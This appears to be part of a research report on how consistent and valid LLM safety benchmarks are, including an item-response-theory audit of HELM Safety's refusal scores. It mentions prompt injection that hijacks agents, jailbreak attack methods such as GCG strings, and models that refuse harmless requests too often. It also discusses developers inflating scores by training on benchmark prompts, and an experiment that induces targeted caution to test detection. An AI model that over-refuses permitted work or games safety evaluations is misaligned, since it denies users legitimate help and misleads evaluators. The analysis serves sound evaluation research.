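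Comparisons of AI agents, which act through software tools, have the same limitation. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests compliance with harmful tasks, but the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in other material can hijack an agent.

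A model can be good at refusing malicious users but bad at ignoring malicious web pages, so this disagreement doesn't show that either benchmark is faulty. Kendall's W also covered only the 11 models with complete results. Ten of them scored 0.00 on a third benchmark, InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found much better agreement between tests of the same behavior, in this case whether a model helps with harmful requests. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with safety on jailbreak versions of StrongREJECT prompts, after an adjustment for the models' general knowledge.

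Their other results show that correlations from a small group of models can be misleading. AgentHarm seemed to conflict with a test of recognizing safe behavior when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. The crossed experiment used 13 models, so the same caution applies to its results.

### What a second score says about familiar prompts

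The crossed experiment did not examine what any model had trained on, so its consequences for reused datasets are inferences. One is that a worse score on a second benchmark may come from the scorer and not from unfamiliar prompts. Let $U_{ij}$ be the unsafe rate on prompt set $i$ according to scorer $j$. The difference between two benchmarks, each with its own scorer, is

$$U_{22} - U_{11} = (U_{21} - U_{11}) + (U_{22} - U_{21})$$

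The first bracket changes only the prompts, and the second changes only the scorer.

For example, the published average unsafe rate was 0.20 on JailbreakBench with its own scorer and 0.45 on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts with StrongREJECT's scorer. JailbreakBench's scorer gave the ForbiddenQuestions prompts a rate of 0.12, so changing the prompts lowered the rate by 0.08 and changing the scorer raised it by 0.33. Someone who saw only the first two figures might wrongly conclude that the models handled the ForbiddenQuestions prompts much worse.

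Exchanging the scorers in the other order could divide the difference differently, because a scorer's strictness depends partly on the prompts. Even a difference measured with one scorer can reflect how difficult the prompts are as well as how familiar they are to the model. Still, using one scorer for both prompt sets rules out a difference between scorers as the explanation. The MART experiment did this, using the same reward model for its own prompts and Anthropic's. The outside tests in which DeepSeek's R1 looked less safe than in its developer's report did not use the report's scorer, which is another reason to treat them as weak evidence of overfitting.

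A change of scorer can also hide a model's weakness on unfamiliar prompts. If the second benchmark has unfamiliar prompts but a more lenient scorer, the model may give more harmful answers and still get a similar published score.

Agreement among these five benchmarks is weak evidence that a model refuses harmful requests in general, because some of them share prompts or a judge. Three contain AdvBench prompts, which can make their scores rise together, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* lists 35 prompts taken from the ForbiddenQuestions set. Three of the five scorers use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so a mistake by that judge could affect several scores in the same direction. Disagreement is more informative because it occurs despite this overlap.

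Developers could make such comparisons much easier by saving the responses behind each published score and letting outside researchers rescore them. The researchers would not need access to the model or its training data, and they could measure how much the scorer affects the results before attributing any remaining difference to the model's familiarity with the prompts.

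## An audit of what HELM Safety's refusal scores measure

Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard publishes a score for every model on every prompt, so outsiders can check what its averages measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used scores from 81 models to examine whether a single trait, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain the results.

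### The leaderboard and its five datasets

Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in November 2024 with 24 models. Four of its five datasets contain harmful requests. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt ones, such as how to make a bomb, and AnthropicRedTeam consists of prompts from Anthropic's red-team transcripts. HarmBench has 400 text behaviors, and XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The fifth dataset, BBQ, tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. The overall score is the average of the five datasets' scores.

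HELM sends HarmBench's behaviors as plain requests, while Mazeika and colleagues applied 16 attack methods to them. When Kaiyom and colleagues added GCG strings to the requests, the scores of nine models fell by an average of about 26%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.63 to 0.28.

Differences in the overall score come mostly from HarmBench. In the late-2025 scores collected by the Future of Life Institute, GPT-5 averaged 0.98 and Grok-4 averaged 0.84. HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of that gap, and the two models differed by at most 0.08 on any other dataset.

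The audit's set of models is now out of date, as the newest are from November 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards have accepted no new evaluations since June 2026.

### Why three of the datasets are saturated

HELM's two judge models rate each response on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating. Even by this standard, mean pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench.

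*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 HELM models scored above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam, but only 19 did on HarmBench. Stanford AIMS labels HarmBench saturated too, which is hard to reconcile with its range of scores, 0.40 to 0.98, in late 2025.

Scores may be saturated because models have become better at refusing harmful requests in general, because the prompts were always easy, or because developers trained on these prompts or similar ones. Stewart and colleagues did not test for contamination, and pass rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

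There is good evidence that many of the prompts were easy. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) introduced new prompts that were meant to be obviously unsafe. In the first tests, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B gave no unsafe responses and GPT-4 gave one. These models almost certainly had not trained on the newly released prompts, so the dataset was saturated from the start for carefully trained models.

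Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) included 200 unsafe prompts in *XSTest* only to catch models that comply with everything. They made these prompts by slightly editing safe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". GPT-4 refused all but one of the 200.

Weaker models have probably caught up because safety training has become much more common. Without a safety instruction, the 15 models that Vidgen and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses 25% of the time on average, and one, Dolly v2, did so 69% of the time. Many of the open models had no safeguards. Because safety training uses harmful requests, higher scores on old prompts don't show how far the improvement extends to other requests.

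Some test prompts have probably entered training data. *WildGuard* reports that WildGuardMix's training set includes 243 prompts from Anthropic's transcripts, taken from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data. HELM uses 995 prompts from the roughly 39,000 attacks. If both sets are random samples of those attacks, they should share about six prompts, which could raise a model's AnthropicRedTeam score by at most 0.6 percentage points. Copies of test prompts in other training sets, or training prompts similar to them, could raise the score further.

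Benchmarks can also become saturated without a leak. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that older benchmarks and those with fewer items tend to be more saturated, and that keeping the test private makes no systematic difference after accounting for age. HELM's four datasets fit this pattern only partly. HarmBench is the newest, but AnthropicRedTeam is saturated despite having the largest number of harmful prompts.

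Researchers could separate the explanations by writing new prompts to the same specifications and running both sets on models from before and after the old prompts were published. If models improved equally on both sets, that would suggest general progress, while a larger improvement on the old prompts would suggest training on them or on very similar prompts. If even the earliest models passed nearly everything, the prompts were easy, and scores could not rise enough to show either of the other effects.

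### Item response theory

HarmBench was the only one of the four datasets with enough variation left for Stewart and colleagues to analyze prompt by prompt. They used item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that allows for some questions being harder or more informative than others. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

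Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, in this case its tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination $a$ determines how steeply that chance rises around that point.

If a request has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 passes 73% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 passes 27% of the time. If the discrimination is 3 instead, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the request separates the two models much better. Researchers estimate all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which requests.

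IRT also shows why saturated datasets are poor at ranking good models. The information a prompt gives about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$. A prompt that a model has a 99% chance of passing therefore gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as an equally discriminating prompt with a 50% chance. Spagliardi and colleagues still assigned abilities from 1.19 to 6.06 to the 67 models that scored above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam. But a model with a score of 0.999 failed only one of 1,000 prompts, so differences near the top depend on a few responses.

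Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models the researchers tested. If most of those models had trained on a request, it would look easy, so IRT can't distinguish requests the models had trained on from requests that are easy.

### Whether HarmBench measures one trait

Two models can have the same HarmBench score and opposite strengths, as in this invented example.

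| Kind of request | Passed by model A | Passed by model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard (200) | 190 | 140 |
| Contextual (100) | 90 | 65 |
| Copyright (100) | 20 | 95 |
| Total (400) | 300 | 300 |

If every item has the same discrimination, an IRT analysis with one ability gives A and B the same value, because their totals are equal. It therefore predicts that both are equally likely to pass a request for song lyrics, although A passes 20% of such requests and B passes 95%. Assigning the copyright requests a higher difficulty doesn't help, since that lowers the prediction for both models. An analysis with a separate ability for each kind of request can fit both models' results.

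Stewart and colleagues compared such analyses on 398 of the original 400 items. For each of five random splits, they hid 20% of the responses, fitted each version of IRT to the rest, and predicted the hidden responses. They measured the errors by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the actual response. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693.

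| Version of IRT | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---:|
| One ability, two-parameter form | 0.470 |
| One ability, equal discrimination for all items | 0.330 |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, not tied to kinds of request | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three abilities: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 0.255 |

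The 0.470 figure exaggerates the case against a single trait. The two-parameter version can give every item the same discrimination, so it should have done at least as well as the equal-discrimination version on the responses used for fitting. The published fit statistics imply that it did worse, so the fitting procedure probably failed to find good values. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 72% and 77% for the actual outcome. The three-ability version did better in all five splits. Going from one ability to three also reduced the log-loss, from 0.330 to 0.263, when both versions used equal discrimination.

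The seven-ability version predicted slightly better than the three-ability one but needed about 300 more fitted values, so Stewart and colleagues prefer three. They don't claim that three is the true number of traits.

Copyright is the clearest outlier. Ability on standard requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual requests, but at only 0.451 with ability on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what a model has memorized. A model that hasn't memorized the lyrics of "Yesterday" can't reproduce them, so it may pass without refusing anything.

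The scorer may also contribute to the separation. HarmBench has its own scorer for copyright, but HELM uses the same two judge models for everything. In Zhang's experiment with a different judge, rewording the instructions changed the copyright results far more than any other results. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat their analysis with HarmBench's original scorers.

The evidence for separating standard from contextual requests is weaker. Without the copyright items, fitting two abilities gave a log-loss of 0.278 and fitting one gave 0.293, a gap of 0.015. But the one-ability fit used the version that had fitted badly on the full data, where switching to either of the other one-ability versions lowered the log-loss by at least 0.14. A better one-ability fit might therefore remove the gap.

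In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks, then looked for common traits in the results for 134 models. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they consider it firmly established only that at least two factors are needed.

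Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that some tendency to refuse carries over between benchmarks. But the study used only 296 HarmBench items and probably left out the copyright ones. Both abilities were also negatively correlated with performance on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. A model can therefore score well on both refusal benchmarks partly by refusing too much.

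AdvBench shared a factor with a health benchmark called Health-ORSC, not with HarmBench. AdvBench and Health-ORSC were the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching phrases, so their shared factor may come partly from the scoring method. The split therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AdvBench measures a different kind of refusal from HarmBench.

### Comparing equally able models from two developers

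If a single trait explained every HarmBench response, two models with the same level of that trait would be equally likely to pass any given item, regardless of developer. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, which had similar mean pass rates (0.866 and 0.889).

They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability, compared the two companies' results on each item within each band, and combined each item's differences across bands. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no difference between the companies. They flagged an item only if, in at least 95% of the simulations, its combined difference exceeded the largest simulated difference on any item.

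When they matched models on a single ability for all of HarmBench, they flagged 13 items with one method and 17 with another. When they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, the counts fell to one and two. The drop is consistent with the single score having mixed different strengths. However, they caution that the separate abilities come from the same items and can absorb real differences between the companies.

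The strict limit also hides smaller differences. A looser limit should flag about 5% of items by chance, or 20 of the 398. With that limit, the first method flagged 94 items under the single score and 50 after separate matching. Some differences between the companies probably remain, but the number of chance flags is hard to predict because responses to similar items are related.

The groups are too small for firm conclusions. With three bands, each has fewer than four Anthropic models on average, and some are near copies, because Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear twice, with and without extended reasoning. The same comparison between 48 closed and 33 open models produced no flags at the strict limit, even though their mean pass rates were 0.776 and 0.507. The method flags unexpected results on particular items, so a difference in overall safety doesn't trigger it.

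In principle, a comparison like this could help detect contamination. If one company had trained on a few HarmBench requests, its models should pass those more often than other models of the same ability. But a difference in policy could produce the same pattern. If the company had trained on the whole benchmark, its models would appear more able, and no single item would stand out.

An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues illustrates this limit. They instructed models to be extra cautious on HarmBench's standard requests, then checked the results for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The check flagged 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to a model's weakest harm category, but only 35% when it applied to every request. Comparing each model's ability with its earlier value caught 84% of the runs where the instruction covered every request,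 but an outsider rarely has results from before and after a model's safety training.

### How training on one kind of request raises the total

Suppose a model passes 60% of each kind of HarmBench request. Its developer then trains it on blunt instructions like AdvBench's until it passes every standard request, but its results on contextual and copyright requests stay the same. Standard requests make up half of HarmBench's text behaviors, so the HarmBench score rises from 60% to 80% and the HELM average rises by 4 points. If the developer instead blocked all song lyrics and book passages, the HarmBench score would rise by 10 points without the model refusing any more requests about bombs or malware.

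R2D2's results were close to the first case, because the training helped much less with contextual requests than with standard ones.

The correlation of 0.785 between standard and contextual ability doesn't rule this out. Companies usually train on many kinds of request at once, so finished models that do well on standard requests tend to do well on contextual ones too. The audit includes no model tested before and after training on only one of these two kinds, so it can't show how much of the benefit would carry over to the other.

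Developers can show such uneven gains by reporting the three HarmBench scores separately, before and after safety training, and stating which kinds of requests they trained on. For the 81 models in the audit, anyone can already calculate the three final scores from HELM's published data.
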